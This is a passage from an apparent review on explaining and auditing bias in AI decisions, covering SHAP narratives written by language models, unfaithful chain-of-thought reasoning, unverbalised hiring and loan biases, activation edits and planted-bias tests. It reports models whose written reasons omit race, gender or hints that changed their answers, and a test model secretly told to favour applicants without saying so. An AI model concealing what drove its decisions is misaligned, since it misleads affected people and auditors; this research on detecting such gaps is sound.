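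The next choice is between local and global explanations, and readers' preferences are a poor guide to it. In the heart disease experiment by Sivaprasad and colleagues, the 49 non-experts whose answers counted rated the two kinds about equally easy to understand. But when they marked which inputs mattered to the model, they made more mistakes after global explanations. With the simpler decision trees, they got 7% of the inputs wrong after a local explanation and 19% after a global one. With the harder trees, they got 13% and 30% wrong. Part of the difference may be because a global explanation contains more inputs to remember. Only 11 participants clearly preferred local explanations, and they also understood them well. The participants were not typical patients, since more than 80% were 30 or younger and the models concerned people of 60 and over.

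The number of reasons also affects how well an explanation suits its reader. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites an experiment with 100 people in which longer explanations slowed readers down and left them less satisfied. But a short list can easily omit a proxy. The invented lender's rejected applicant scores 0.35 below the average, and a letter that mentions only income accounts for 0.20 of that, or 57%. Grouping related inputs helps. When district's weight is split among seven inputs, each might be too small to make the list, but a single line, "where you live", can give their total contribution.

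Hind and colleagues propose training a model on examples that each include a decision and an expert's reason for it, such as "insufficient salary". The model then predicts a reason along with each decision, in words the bank's staff already use. They expect this to help expose bias, because people will find biased decisions harder to justify. That may happen, but the model can only give reasons that experts wrote in its training examples. If no expert wrote "lives in the wrong district", the model can't give an applicant that reason. Earnest's drop-down menu similarly left out the college default rate. Vague labels can also disguise a proxy. A loan officer who reads "lives outside district 1" may know who lives there, but "weak residential profile" sounds like a financial measure.

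The remaining choices are the medium and whether readers can ask further questions. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2024), in *The AI-DEC*, asked 16 workers in health care, finance and management to design explanations for the AI systems they used, with a deck of cards showing the options. One radiologist made two versions:

- Experts would get a list of alternative possibilities with rankings and performance figures. It would appear only on request, and they could not reply to it.
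- Trainees would get causes and examples, in words and diagrams, after every output, and could ask questions.

An emergency doctor made a technical explanation for colleagues and one with metaphors and diagrams for patients. A loan officer wanted to test how changes to an application would affect the result, so they could advise customers. Lee and colleagues found out what these workers wanted but did not test whether the designs improved anyone's decisions.

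A what-if tool like the loan officer's can reveal a proxy only if it lets the user change that input.

### One rejection in four versions

According to CERRE's *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023), a report from the Centre on Regulation in Europe, making an explanation simpler means omitting information, some of which may be important to some readers. The invented lender's rejected applicant from group B shows what that can cost. The lender could describe this rejection in four ways, all of them accurate:

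| Version | Content | Names district? | Compares groups? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's table | Income −0.20, district −0.15, group 0. On average, district adds 0.09 in A and subtracts 0.09 in B. | Yes | Yes |
| Loan officer's screen | "No steady income. Lives outside district 1." | Yes | No |
| Applicant's letter | "With a steady income, we would have approved your loan." | No | No |
| Auditor's report | The lender approves 90% of group A and 60% of group B. | No | Yes |

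The evidence of bias is lost in two steps. The loan officer's screen leaves out the comparison of groups in the developer's table, so the officer can see that the applicant's district counted but not that this affects group B more than group A. The letter to the applicant also leaves out the district, so nothing in it would lead the applicant to suspect bias.

The auditor, by contrast, sees the gap but not its cause. An auditor who also saw the applicant's letter might wrongly conclude that fewer people in B have steady income, when half of each group does. One more table, showing how many people in each group live in each district and how many of them the lender approves, would prevent this mistake.

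The other versions need only small additions. The officer's screen could show that 80% of applicants outside district 1 belong to group B. The letter could list both reasons and where to find the approval rates by group. It would still be short, and the applicant could connect the rejection to the gap. The lender may not want to publish those rates, but that doesn't mean customers couldn't understand them.

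### Language models as narrators

Writing separate versions by hand is slow, so organisations can have a language model do it. A program calculates the SHAP values for a case, selects the largest few, and puts them in a prompt with the person's data and instructions about the reader. The language model then turns the other model's attributions into prose.

People tend to like narrative explanations. *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models* (2023) reports four surveys in which narratives improved comprehension and seemed more convincing and easier to use. In a test of clinical explanations, *NEURON* (2026) gives narratives an overall score of 0.81 on criteria meant to reflect human needs, compared with 0.56 for raw SHAP output. The narratives covered about 94% of the total SHAP contribution, which is good for a summary, but a proxy could be in the other 6%.

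A language model narrating an explanation may write something that sounds right but doesn't match the numbers. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026) tested five language models on 400 cases with unfavourable predictions, drawn from credit, employment and education data. Each prompt included the three largest SHAP values. Following an approach from *How good is my story?* (2024), the study checked whether the narratives correctly gave the inputs' values, the direction of their effects and their order of importance. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got the direction right 98.6% of the time, but the much smaller GPT-4o mini did so only 71.2% of the time. All five models almost always mentioned the three inputs.

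In 86% of the direction errors, the narrator presented something that had counted in the person's favour as a reason for the unfavourable decision. Van den Bulck and colleagues call the most frequent errors "plausible falsehoods". In a Saudi employment dataset, for example, one to five years of experience always helped, but in 37 of 39 cases GPT-4o mini wrote that it hurt. Twice as many women as men had that much experience. As a result, the model gave only 37% of women the right direction for the most important input, compared with 70% of men. Younger employees fared worse than older ones for the same reason, and changing the age in the prompt made almost no difference.

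If the invented lender raised its threshold to 0.7, it would reject people in district 1 who have no steady income, even though their address adds 0.15 to their scores. A narrator looking for reasons for these rejections might claim, plausibly but falsely, that the address counted against them, and readers would then think the lender penalises a district it favours.

More accurate models had a different problem. In law school data, Claude Sonnet 4.6 added a disclaimer such as "your gender and race played no role in this decision" for 38% of non-white applicants and 12% of white ones. The prompt limited narratives to 250 words, so those with a disclaimer covered fewer of the applicant's other characteristics. The invented lender could truthfully tell applicants that group was not an input, but people in group B would probably take this to mean that the lender treats both groups alike. A narrator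 should not add such a disclaimer unless someone has checked for proxies.

Removing protected attributes from the prompt mostly stopped the disclaimers but not the plausible falsehoods, which came from other inputs. Only the two most expensive models showed no significant differences between groups, and only when those attributes were removed. Even then, the samples were too small to rule out minor differences. Newer models will probably make fewer errors of direction. It is less clear that they will stop adding disclaimers, since one of the most accurate models tested added the most.

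### Checking the narrator

Errors of direction, value and order are fairly easy to catch automatically, because the correct answers are in the SHAP output. He and Martens (2026), in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, had a language model extract the claims from each narrative and a simple program compare them with the SHAP values. The model that wrote the narrative then received a list of errors and rewrote it. The researchers chose to start from the worst of four sets of 100 narratives, in which about 30 narratives contained an error. After two rewrites by Claude Sonnet 4.5, only three did. Adding a critic to provide more detailed instructions did not help, and adding one to suggest smoother prose made the order of importance less accurate in most datasets.

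*Who Are You Explaining To?* describes a system that writes explanations for different readers and checks each one against the same fixed record of the case. One language model plans the explanation for a clinician, patient or data scientist, another writes it, and a third reviews it and can send it back twice. In one case, the reviewer caught a draft for a patient that listed hypertension and gender among the reasons for predicting a stroke, although both had lowered the predicted risk. Judges preferred the system's explanations for clinicians and patients to those of 11 alternatives, but for data scientists a single prompt that named the audience did better.

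These checks don't test whether the attributions are correct, and can miss whatever the program leaves out of the prompt. He and Martens used the top four inputs in their main experiments. If a proxy ranked fifth, a narrative could pass every check without mentioning it. The rule for selecting inputs therefore deserves as much scrutiny for bias as the text does. The lender could require the narrator to include every input the lender has flagged as a proxy, whatever its rank.

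An accurate narrative may still not help its reader. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) tested narratives about forecasts of a household's electricity use, with language models as the readers. The narratives did not significantly improve the readers' accuracy on any of five tasks. When the researchers corrupted the forecasting model's inputs, readers given only the data and SHAP values recognised 30% of the resulting forecasts as unreliable, while those also given a narrative recognised 15%. Results from language models are only weak evidence about people, but they suggest that satisfaction surveys are not enough to show whether an explanation helps.

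### Writing for one person

Narrators can also adapt an explanation to an individual. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) cites work on clinical systems in which junior doctors benefited from firm guidance, while senior doctors preferred suggestions. In *Mind the Prompt* (2026), a language model adapted explanations of task plans to readers with different expertise, and their understanding tended to rise afterwards. But it is hard to tell whether a text suits its reader. In a construction example from the same paper, independent evaluators correctly identified the intended kind of reader only about half the time.

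Personalisation can make bias harder to find if it changes the reasons as well as the tone. The invented lender might reject two applicants with identical inputs, then send one a letter about income and the other a letter about income and district, because the narrator predicted that only the second would want the detail. Anyone comparing the letters would wrongly conclude that the lender had rejected the two applicants for different reasons. Fixing the list of reasons before the narrator receives any information about the reader would prevent this.

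## Language models that explain their own decisions

A program can check a narrator's text against the SHAP values it describes. When a language model both makes the decision and writes the reasons, there are no such values to check the reasons against. A lender might still be tempted to send those reasons to applicants, since they are fluent, specific to the case and cost almost nothing.

Feature attribution and counterfactual methods run the model on altered inputs and calculate an explanation from its outputs, so anyone can repeat the calculation. A self-explanation is instead more text from the same model, which generates each word or part of a word based on the text before it. Nothing in this process ensures that the stated reasons match what produced the decision.

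If the model gives its decision before its reasons, the reasons can't have influenced the decision. Many models instead write step-by-step reasoning, known as a *chain of thought*, before they decide. This reasoning can affect the decision because the model draws on it when it writes the decision. But the model also draws on the application, so an applicant's name could influence both the reasoning and the decision without the reasoning mentioning it.

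### Reasons that leave out the cause

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave an early demonstration that a model's explanation can omit what influenced its answer. According to *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025), Turpin's team reordered the options in multiple-choice questions, which led models to choose different answers. The models' reasoning never mentioned the order and justified whichever answer they had chosen. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes later cases in which models wrote that they saw no hint in a question, even though a hint had changed their answer.

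The order of the options still affects some models. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026) asked several models each question about social groups twice, swapping the two options the second time. One model, Laya, chose option A with a probability of 0.83 when A was "poor people" and 0.84 when A was "rich people". An auditor who tried only one order would have mistaken this bias toward the letter A for a bias about the poor or the rich.

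A model's explanations can also omit a social characteristic that affected its answers. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) includes a question about a man and a woman. Gender affected Claude 3.5 Sonnet's and GPT-3.5's answers in opposite directions, but neither model's explanations mentioned it.

An omission does not prove that the rest of the reasoning is false. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. The hypothetical lender's letter about steady income is likewise true but incomplete. But someone looking for bias needs to know the missing factor.

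### Hiring prompts with realistic detail

Hints and reordered options are artificial, so tests that use them are weak evidence about whether models also leave race or gender out of their explanations when they screen job applicants. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave language models real résumés from IT workers and changed the names to suggest a different race or gender. The prompts told the models not to discriminate. With simple prompts this seemed to work, and the gaps in interview rates were close to zero. When they added a company's name, location and culture, or asked for only the top 10% of candidates, gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared, always in favour of Black and female candidates.

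Asking the models to reason before answering changed their decisions, but the reasoning didn't reveal their bias. With a description of Meta's culture in the prompt, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 4 Sonnet favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. The gap disappeared when they had to reason first, but a gap returned when the researchers also asked for the top 10%. (That test used an older Claude model because the newer one rejected nearly everyone.) Neither a keyword search nor a review by GPT-4o found any mention of race or gender in the justifications.

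Karvonen and Marks then examined Claude 4 Sonnet, which was trained to reason, in a setting where it favoured Black and female candidates by 10 to 11 points. For 63 résumés, changing the name reversed the decision, and the reasoning never mentioned this. Karvonen notes in *Race and Gender Bias as an Example of Unfaithful Chain of Thought* that models in experiments with artificial hints often do mention the hint, with faithfulness rates of around 20% to 40%. Karvonen also accepts a reader's criticism there that the prompts contained almost no description of the job. The prompts are more realistic than earlier ones, but still less realistic than what a recruiter would use.

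### Searching for factors nobody suspected

Karvonen and Marks tested for race and gender bias because they already suspected it. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for factors to test. It calls a bias *unverbalised* if changing a factor shifts the model's decisions significantly in one direction and the model cites that factor in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision flips.

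The search starts with 30 applications, three from each of ten clusters of similar ones. A language model reads them, without seeing the tested model's decisions, and proposes factors that a biased or dishonest person might use without admitting it. For each factor, a language model writes two versions of each application, one with the factor and one without. Another model checks a sample of these pairs for other relevant differences, and the search drops the factor if fewer than 75% of the sampled pairs pass. It also drops any factor that the tested model cites in more than 30% of its ordinary reasoning.

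The remaining factors go through a paired-input test on a growing number of applications. Let n₊ be the number of pairs in which the model approves only the version with the factor, and n₋ the number in which it approves only the version without it. If the factor made no difference, the two numbers should be about equal. *McNemar's test* measures how far apart they are, in its usual form as

(n₊ − n₋)² / (n₊ + n₋)

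Pairs in which both versions get the same decision do not count. Testing many factors would produce some significant results by chance, so the researchers apply the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the usual p-value limit of 0.05 by the number of factors. With 100 factors, each would need a p-value below 0.0005.

Suppose a language model made the invented lender's decisions by following the formula exactly, and wrote its own reasons. Moving every applicant into and out of district 1 would flip 500 decisions, all in the same direction, so n₊ = 500, n₋ = 0 and the statistic is 500, far beyond chance. If the model cited the address in 100 of the 500 pairs, or 20%, the search would report district as an unverbalised bias. If it cited the address in 200, or 40%, the search would drop district, even though the address would go unmentioned in the other 300 pairs. The search could therefore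 find the district effect, provided that the language model proposing factors included addresses.

### What the search found

Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models on hiring, loan approval and university admissions, with between 1,336 and 2,500 applications available for each task. The effects they reported range from 1.5 to 6 percentage points. Every effect of gender favoured women, and every effect of race or ethnicity favoured the minority. The search also found factors that the researchers had not set out to test, such as Spanish fluency and a formal tone:

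| Model and task | Version favoured | Difference in approval rate (points) | Flipped cases that cite the factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, loans | Minority ethnicity | 6.0 | 1.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, loans | Minority religion | 3.7 | 12.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B, loans | Formal tone | 4.4 | 2.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B, loans | Flawless English | 3.5 | 1.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, admissions | Female applicant | 4.3 | 10.9% |
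| QwQ-32B, hiring | Fluent Spanish | 4.0 | 11.8% |

One loan application came from a janitor with a stated income of $156,564. When the applicant was Caucasian, Claude Sonnet 4 called the income exceptionally high for a janitor, raised the possibility of fraud and rejected the application. When the applicant was African American, it called the same figure a "strong income level" and approved the loan. Each argument is reasonable on its own, and a rejection notice based on the first would give the applicant a believable reason. Only comparing the two responses shows that ethnicity may have affected how the model treated the income.

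The researchers use "bias" to mean any systematic shift in decisions, and leave others to judge whether a factor is unfair. An employer may have a good reason to prefer a Spanish speaker, although the job description in this test did not ask for one.

The results also give some support to self-explanations. On loans, 99 factors significantly affected QwQ-32B's decisions, and the model cited 96 of them often enough for the search to exclude them. Some of the excluded effects were much larger than the unverbalised ones. In one hiring test, better English raised the approval rate by 21.5 percentage points, and the model cited language in 79% of its responses. The written reasons revealed most of the factors that affected decisions but omitted some, including race and gender.

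Training a model to reason did not clearly help. A model built from the same base as QwQ-32B, but without its reasoning training, cited 104 of 107 significant factors. Both models had three unverbalised biases on the loan task. In earlier research that Arcuschin and colleagues cite, reasoning models mentioned artificial hints 59% of the time, compared with 7% for other models. That advantage may not extend to factors that occur naturally in an application.

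### Model-written tests and model judges

The search uses language models, which can introduce errors, at nearly every step. The check on the paired versions removed 42% of the proposed factors, but some flawed pairs probably passed. In a published example testing formal tone, the casual applicant wants to "take a nice vacation", while the formal applicant wants a vacation for "my family and me". The model may have responded to the mention of family as well as the tone.

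The check also removed factors that deserved a test. The versions meant to suggest an older applicant added jobs from twenty years ago, which changed the person's experience as well as their age. Dropping age was correct, but it left age bias untested. A factor missing from the results may therefore still have had an effect.

The judge that decides whether a model has cited a factor agreed with human annotators on 84 of 100 samples, and most of its errors were finding a citation where the annotators saw none. To test the whole search, Arcuschin and colleagues gave a model secret instructions to favour certain applicants and not mention it. The search found 34 of the 40 biases planted this way. It missed the other six because the judge mistook related words in ordinary financial reasoning for a citation. The planted biases were probably easier to detect than a shift of two or three points,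 because the instructions told the model always to approve or reject certain applicants. About a third of the effects reported for real models have 95% confidence intervals that include zero, so the smaller effects need replicating.

Under the definition of unverbalised bias, a model that writes that race is "not a factor" has cited race. A model could therefore favour one group, deny doing so every time and have no unverbalised bias. Grok 4.1 Fast often commented on applicants' backgrounds, and in loan decisions it sometimes called them "irrelevant to financial underwriting". The disclaimers that Van den Bulck and colleagues found in SHAP narratives would also count as citations. An auditor should count denials separately from admissions.

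### Which groups gain and lose

Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that models may favour women and minorities because developers overcorrected when training them to avoid discrimination, but they had no direct evidence for this. Testing it requires comparing a model before and after *post-training*, the stage at which developers take a model already trained on large amounts of text and train it to follow instructions and social norms.

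*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) covers 29 models and 177 occupations, and compares ten pairs of models from before and after post-training. Post-training made the advantage for women and for Black candidates about five times as large. Across all the post-trained models, women were 13% more likely to be selected than otherwise identical men, and Black candidates were 8% more likely than White ones. Disabled candidates were 6% less likely to be selected, a penalty that post-training had more than doubled. In earlier experiments, human employers gave 41% fewer positive responses to disabled candidates and 32% fewer to Black candidates.

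Older applicants can also be at a disadvantage. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) compared ten recent open models with their versions from before post-training. Each model chose between two candidates for a job. The researchers signalled age only through the graduation date, which avoids confusing age with experience, the problem that made the automated search fail. Post-training made the models 3.6% less likely to call back older applicants.

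It also made the models agree more with one another. The share of applicants they consistently rejected rose from 5.6% to 17.3%. Among the post-trained models, this share ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% depending on the applicant's combination of race, gender and age. The models agreed more partly because they paid more attention to relevant qualifications. Still, an applicant whom ten employers rejected could receive ten sensible explanations without any of them showing that the employers' models shared a preference.

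These findings fit poorly with the null results of Vohra and Ravikiran, whose requests were easy to recognise as fairness tests. Karvonen and Marks found that gaps could appear only when the prompts contained realistic detail, so finding no gap with one prompt is weak evidence that there would be none with another.

### Instructions, missing names and refusals

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to ignore gender. Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, tested this in Japanese with 60 résumés, 12 pairs of male and female names and five models. The models scored each candidate from 1 to 10 and then gave reasons, so the reasons could not have influenced the scores. On average, candidates with female names scored 0.16 points higher. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed the second-strongest preference, after GPT-4o. Telling the models to disregard the candidate's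 name and gender made no significant difference, though the researchers tried only one wording.

Removing the names eliminated nearly all of the gap, as it had to, because the male and female versions of each résumé were otherwise identical. Real résumés contain other clues. When Karvonen and Marks replaced names with college affiliations, models still favoured candidates linked to historically Black colleges over those linked to mostly White ones. The affiliation acted as a proxy, much as district does for the invented lender.

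When a placeholder replaced the name, GPT-4o refused 42% of requests, so Hoffstedde and colleagues had to leave it out of that comparison. Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2025) argue more generally in *Silenced Biases* that fairness tests which treat a refusal as a fair answer can miss preferences that the model still has.

### Looking inside the model

A model's written reasons can leave out what drove its decision, so researchers with access to its internals sometimes instead examine its *activations*, the numbers it computes as it processes a text.

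Karvonen and Marks used activations to reduce bias. They ran each model on invented decision scenarios that differed in the person's race, averaged the activations for each race, and took the difference between the two averages. After rescaling, this gives a direction u along which the model's activations vary with race. They then found the midpoint b between the two averages along that direction. Whenever the model processes a new application, the method replaces each set of activations v with

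v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b) × u

Here ⟨v, u⟩ is the position of v along the direction u. If White candidates averaged 3 along u and Black candidates averaged 1, the method would set every candidate's position to 2 and leave the rest of the activations unchanged. The researchers did the same for gender.

The edit usually reduced the gaps in interview rates to below 1 point, and always to below 2.5. It also worked when only a college affiliation hinted at race, even though the direction came from a separate set of invented scenarios. If neutralising the model's representation of race removes the gap, the gap probably depended on that representation, whatever reasons the model gave.

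The edit lowered accuracy on a general knowledge test by 0.1 percentage points for Mistral Small and by 3.7 for Gemma 3 12B. The researchers did not compare the edit with further training against bias, so it is unclear which works better. An employer that can access a commercial model only through its developer's interface cannot make the edit.

Wang and colleagues used internal representations to study why disabled candidates fared worse. In the post-training data for the model Olmo 3, texts advocating equality for disabled people were 34% rarer than texts advocating gender equality and 40% rarer than texts advocating racial equality. Post-training had shifted the final layer's contribution towards hiring women and Black candidates, and slightly against hiring disabled candidates. The difference in the data may help explain the penalty, but the researchers did not test this by changing the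 data and retraining the model. *Fairness Pruning* looks for individual neurons that react differently to demographic attributes, so far only in models of up to 3 billion parameters.

All of these methods require someone to choose the attribute to look for. They also target only what the model represents about a person's group, and bias can arise in other ways. Neutralising a language model's representation of group could help if the model inferred group from an applicant's district and then favoured group A. But if the model gave district the same weight as the invented lender's formula does, the 30-point gap would remain even if the edit worked perfectly.

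## Testing an explanation against a known bias

If an explanation shows no sign of bias, either the model is fair or the explanation missed the bias. Testing a method on models whose biases are already known shows how often it misses them. Arcuschin and colleagues planted biases in a model to check their automated search in this way.

### How the test works

The tester needs a biased model and a comparable model without the bias. The tester can plant the bias by altering the training data, or use a real bias that someone has measured independently, for instance with a paired-input test. Either way, the tester has to confirm that the biased model relies on the relevant feature and the other model does not, because training does not always produce the intended bias.

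The tester then gives explanations of both models to a reader, or to an automatic detection rule, without revealing which model is which or what to look for. Flagging the biased model is a hit, and flagging the clean one is a false alarm. Both counts matter because a reader who flags every model catches every biased one but also flags every clean one.

The invented lender can serve as the biased model. For a clean one, replace district with savings (S), which half of each group has, independently of income:

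score = 0.2 + 0.4·I + 0.3·S

This lender approves 75% of each group. For a rejected applicant, marginal SHAP gives −0.20 for income and −0.15 for savings, the same numbers as the original lender's applicant got for income and district. Three possible detection rules give different results:

| Flag the model if | District lender (biased) | Savings lender (clean) |
|---|---|---|
| Group's own contribution is not zero | Miss | Correctly passed |
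| Any input except income contributes 0.1 or more, in either direction | Hit | False alarm |
| Any input's mean contribution differs between groups by 0.1 or more | Hit | Correctly passed |

Only the last rule tells the two lenders apart.

### Signals planted in images and biographies

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) ran this kind of test on image models in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They planted *spurious signals*, features that go with one answer in the training data but are unrelated to the task. In a set of hand X-rays used to estimate bone age, for example, they added a hospital tag to the images of everyone who had not reached puberty. They also used a striped pattern and a blurred background as signals, and ran tests on knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

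They counted a model as biased if adding the signal to other images moved more than 85% of them into the matching class. A model was normal if none of the signals moved as many as 10%. They then compared the models' attribution maps, which highlight the parts of an image that contributed to the output, using a similarity score that reaches 1 for identical maps. For the hospital tag on hand X-rays, four attribution methods gave these results:

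| Maps compared | Question | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Biased model, image with the tag; ideal map highlighting only the tag | Does the method find a known signal? (High is good) | 0.65–0.81 |
| Biased and normal models, image without the tag | Would the bias escape someone who has no tagged images? (High is bad) | 0.35–0.75 |
| Normal model, image with the tag; ideal map highlighting only the tag | Does the method raise false alarms? (High is bad) | 0.46–0.61 |

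The attribution methods highlighted the tag when the model relied on it, but also partly highlighted it when the model did not. They were unreliable for the blur. The researchers also tested TCAV, which measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user supplies. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes with fewer false alarms, but only when the researchers supplied them as concepts. It missed the blur even when they supplied it. In an experiment with 200 people, participants who did not know about the signals did not clearly reject the biased models, whichever explanation they saw.

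Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods cannot reliably reveal an unknown signal. The second row of the table supports this less than it seems to. Three of the four methods scored below 0.4, which the researchers treat as weak similarity, so the maps differed between biased and normal models. But maps from two separately trained normal models might differ just as much.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, object to the similarity scores. In their simulation, maps of pure noise scored 0.965 for finding a known signal, almost as high as the 1.000 for ideal maps. They instead trained a classifier to judge from an explanation whether the model behind it was biased. For each planted signal, they trained 100 biased and 100 normal models on simple images, used 70 of each to train the classifier, and tested it on the rest. When the signal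 was a small square, the classifier was right 80% of the time from attribution maps and 89% from lists of influential training images, compared with 50% for guessing. The classifier did well even on some images without the square.

Explanations can therefore contain evidence of a signal that people viewing them miss. However, the classifier learned from 140 models labelled as biased or normal, and all the biased ones had the same signal. An auditor with one suspicious model has no such labelled set for training a classifier.

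A planted bias is easier to see when it consists of words. In *On the Interplay between Fairness and Explainability*, Brandl, Bugliarello and Chalkidis (2023) trained models to identify medical occupations from biographies in which every nurse and psychologist was a woman and every surgeon, dentist and physician was a man. The ordinary model identified no male nurses correctly. Attributions gave high scores to words such as "she" and "her" for female nurses and counted "he" against male ones. The researchers knew which bias to look for, but most readers who didn't would probably still find it odd that "she" was a reason to call someone a nurse.

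### Three uses in hate speech detection

Most real biases are subtler than this. In *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) measured biases that already existed in models that classify online comments as toxic or not. The models included BERT, an older language model they trained for the task, and Qwen3-4B, a small chat model they prompted. They tested three uses of explanations, and the results differed.

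The first use was detecting biased predictions. For each comment, the researchers replaced the words for one group with words for another, such as "black" with "white", and recorded how far the model's probability for its original answer moved. This paired-input test gave them a measure of bias that did not depend on any explanation. They then calculated attributions for the original comment, took the largest one on any identity word, and checked whether it was higher when the measured bias was higher. For race, the correlations included:

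| Explanation method | BERT | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion (remove each word and record the change), ignoring direction | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| Gradient, ignoring direction | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Attention weights | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| KernelSHAP (a way of estimating SHAP values) | 0.21 | 0.02 |

The best methods worked well for BERT. The gradient method was also useful for sorting Qwen3-4B's predictions, although the correlations for that model look low. In the higher-scoring half of 4,000 predictions, changing the group moved the probability by an average of 5.02 percentage points, compared with 0.09 in the lower-scoring half. Occlusion may have an advantage in this test because removing an identity word is much like replacing it.

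In the main test, nobody read the explanations. A rule checked them automatically, using an existing list of identity words. The list did not have to be complete, since a handful of pronouns worked nearly as well for gender as 222 words for each sex, but someone had to suspect gender bias first. In a small additional study, six people used explanations to rate 48 predictions for racial bias. Their ratings correlated with the measured bias at up to 0.43, but they knew from the question which bias to look for.

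Language models were worse than the gradient method at identifying biased predictions. When the researchers asked Qwen3-4B which of its own 4,000 predictions relied on bias or stereotypes, it flagged only 86, and those were less biased on average than the rest. The much larger GPT-OSS-120B did better, but still much worse than the gradient method.

The second use was choosing the fairest of several models. The researchers ranked models by their average attribution on identity words, then compared this ranking with the measured bias on new comments. No explanation method consistently did as well as running the word replacement test on a sample of comments, and the test usually took less computation. Wang and colleagues suggest that training against bias changes how a model's attributions behave, so scores from different models are hard to compare and a lower score may not mean a fairer model.

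The third use was reducing bias during training, by penalising the model for relying on identity words:

total loss = task loss + α × average attribution on identity words

The weight α sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty reduced several measures of bias with little loss of accuracy, but it did not reduce every measure in every case. With integrated gradients as the attribution method, the gap between the shares of toxic Black-related and toxic White-related comments that BERT missed fell from 8.9 to 2.1 percentage points. But the gap in overall accuracy between the two groups of comments rose from 1.6 to 3.3 points, even in the version tuned to reduce it.

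Such a penalty might remove the bias from a model's explanations but not from the model itself, so the researchers repeated the first test on the newly trained models. Attention became much less useful for detecting the remaining bias, especially when the penalty had targeted attention itself. Occlusion and most of the gradient methods that ignore direction still worked.

### Why faithfulness scores are not enough

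Planting biases takes effort, so researchers more often score explanations for faithfulness. The usual measures remove the inputs that an explanation ranks highest and check whether the output changes. If x is the full input and f(x) the output, then

comprehensiveness = |f(x) − f(x without the top inputs)|

sufficiency = |f(x) − f(only the top inputs)|

High comprehensiveness is good, because removing important inputs should change the output. Low sufficiency is good, because the important inputs alone should nearly reproduce it. (Some studies reverse the scale for sufficiency.)

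The invented lender's rejected applicant has a score of 0.2. Suppose that "removing" an input means replacing it with its average, 0.5, and that each explanation names only one input:

| Input named | Score without it | Comprehensiveness | Score with it alone | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| District | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Group | 0.20 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.35 |

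A *deletion curve* shows the output as the tester removes inputs one by one, starting with the most important. An *insertion curve* starts with every input removed and shows the output as the tester puts them back in the same order. With a good ranking, the output changes early on both curves. With income first, the deletion curve runs 0.20, 0.40, 0.55 and the insertion curve runs 0.55, 0.35, 0.20. With district first, the deletion curve runs 0.20, 0.35, 0.55 and the insertion curve runs 0.55, 0.40, 0.20. Income first is better on both curves because the first step changes the output by 0.20, compared with 0.15 for district.

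All four measures therefore rate the explanation that names income best, even though income contributes nothing to the 30-point gap. That rating is correct for this applicant, whose score depends more on income than on district, but the measures do not compare groups.

Wang and colleagues found no clear link between faithfulness and detecting bias either. On BERT, DecompX scored best of 15 methods on two measures of faithfulness, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, but its correlation with measured racial bias was only 0.40. Occlusion that ignores direction had the highest correlation, 0.66, and almost the worst comprehensiveness. One reason is that faithfulness measures cover every word in a comment, but the bias test covers only the identity words.

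### Does reducing bias change faithfulness?

Two studies suggest that auditors cannot use either faithfulness or fairness as a sign of the other. Brandl and colleagues tested methods meant to make models fairer, using five on ordinary biographies and four of those on cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The results were mixed. On the biographies, the gap in performance between men and women was 2.0 points without the methods and between 1.0 and 4.2 points with them, depending on the method. Sufficiency, a measure of faithfulness on which higher is better, barely moved, from 88.5 to between 87.3 and 88.5. On the court cases, sufficiency went from 77.4 to between 77.0 and 78.8.

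The researchers calculated sufficiency for every model with the same separate classifier. The stable scores therefore measure whether the highlighted words are enough for that classifier, and are only indirect evidence of what the retrained models relied on.

El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, used the model's own outputs and got a different result. They trained LegalBERT, a language model for legal text, to predict which human rights violations applicants had alleged. A second version had an extra penalty meant to weaken stereotypes, which pushed apart its representations of opposites describing warmth and competence. They repeated the training five times with different random starting points:

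| Measure (lower is better) | Ordinary training | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome gap by gender | 0.149 | 0.156 |
| Outcome gap by ethnicity | 0.119 | 0.117 |
| Sufficiency of SHAP explanations, top 5% of the text | 0.128 | 0.170 |

Bias hardly changed, but the explanations became less faithful in all five runs. The same happened when the researchers paired the words at random, so the cause was probably this kind of penalty in general, not its focus on stereotypes. Someone monitoring only the explanations would have seen a clear change and might have wrongly concluded that the model's fairness had changed too.

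The study cannot show what happens to explanations when a method reduces bias, because the method it tested did not. Its gender comparison is also weak because the researchers assigned cases to groups by keyword, which left 931 cases in one group and 69 in the other.

### Explanation tools for credit

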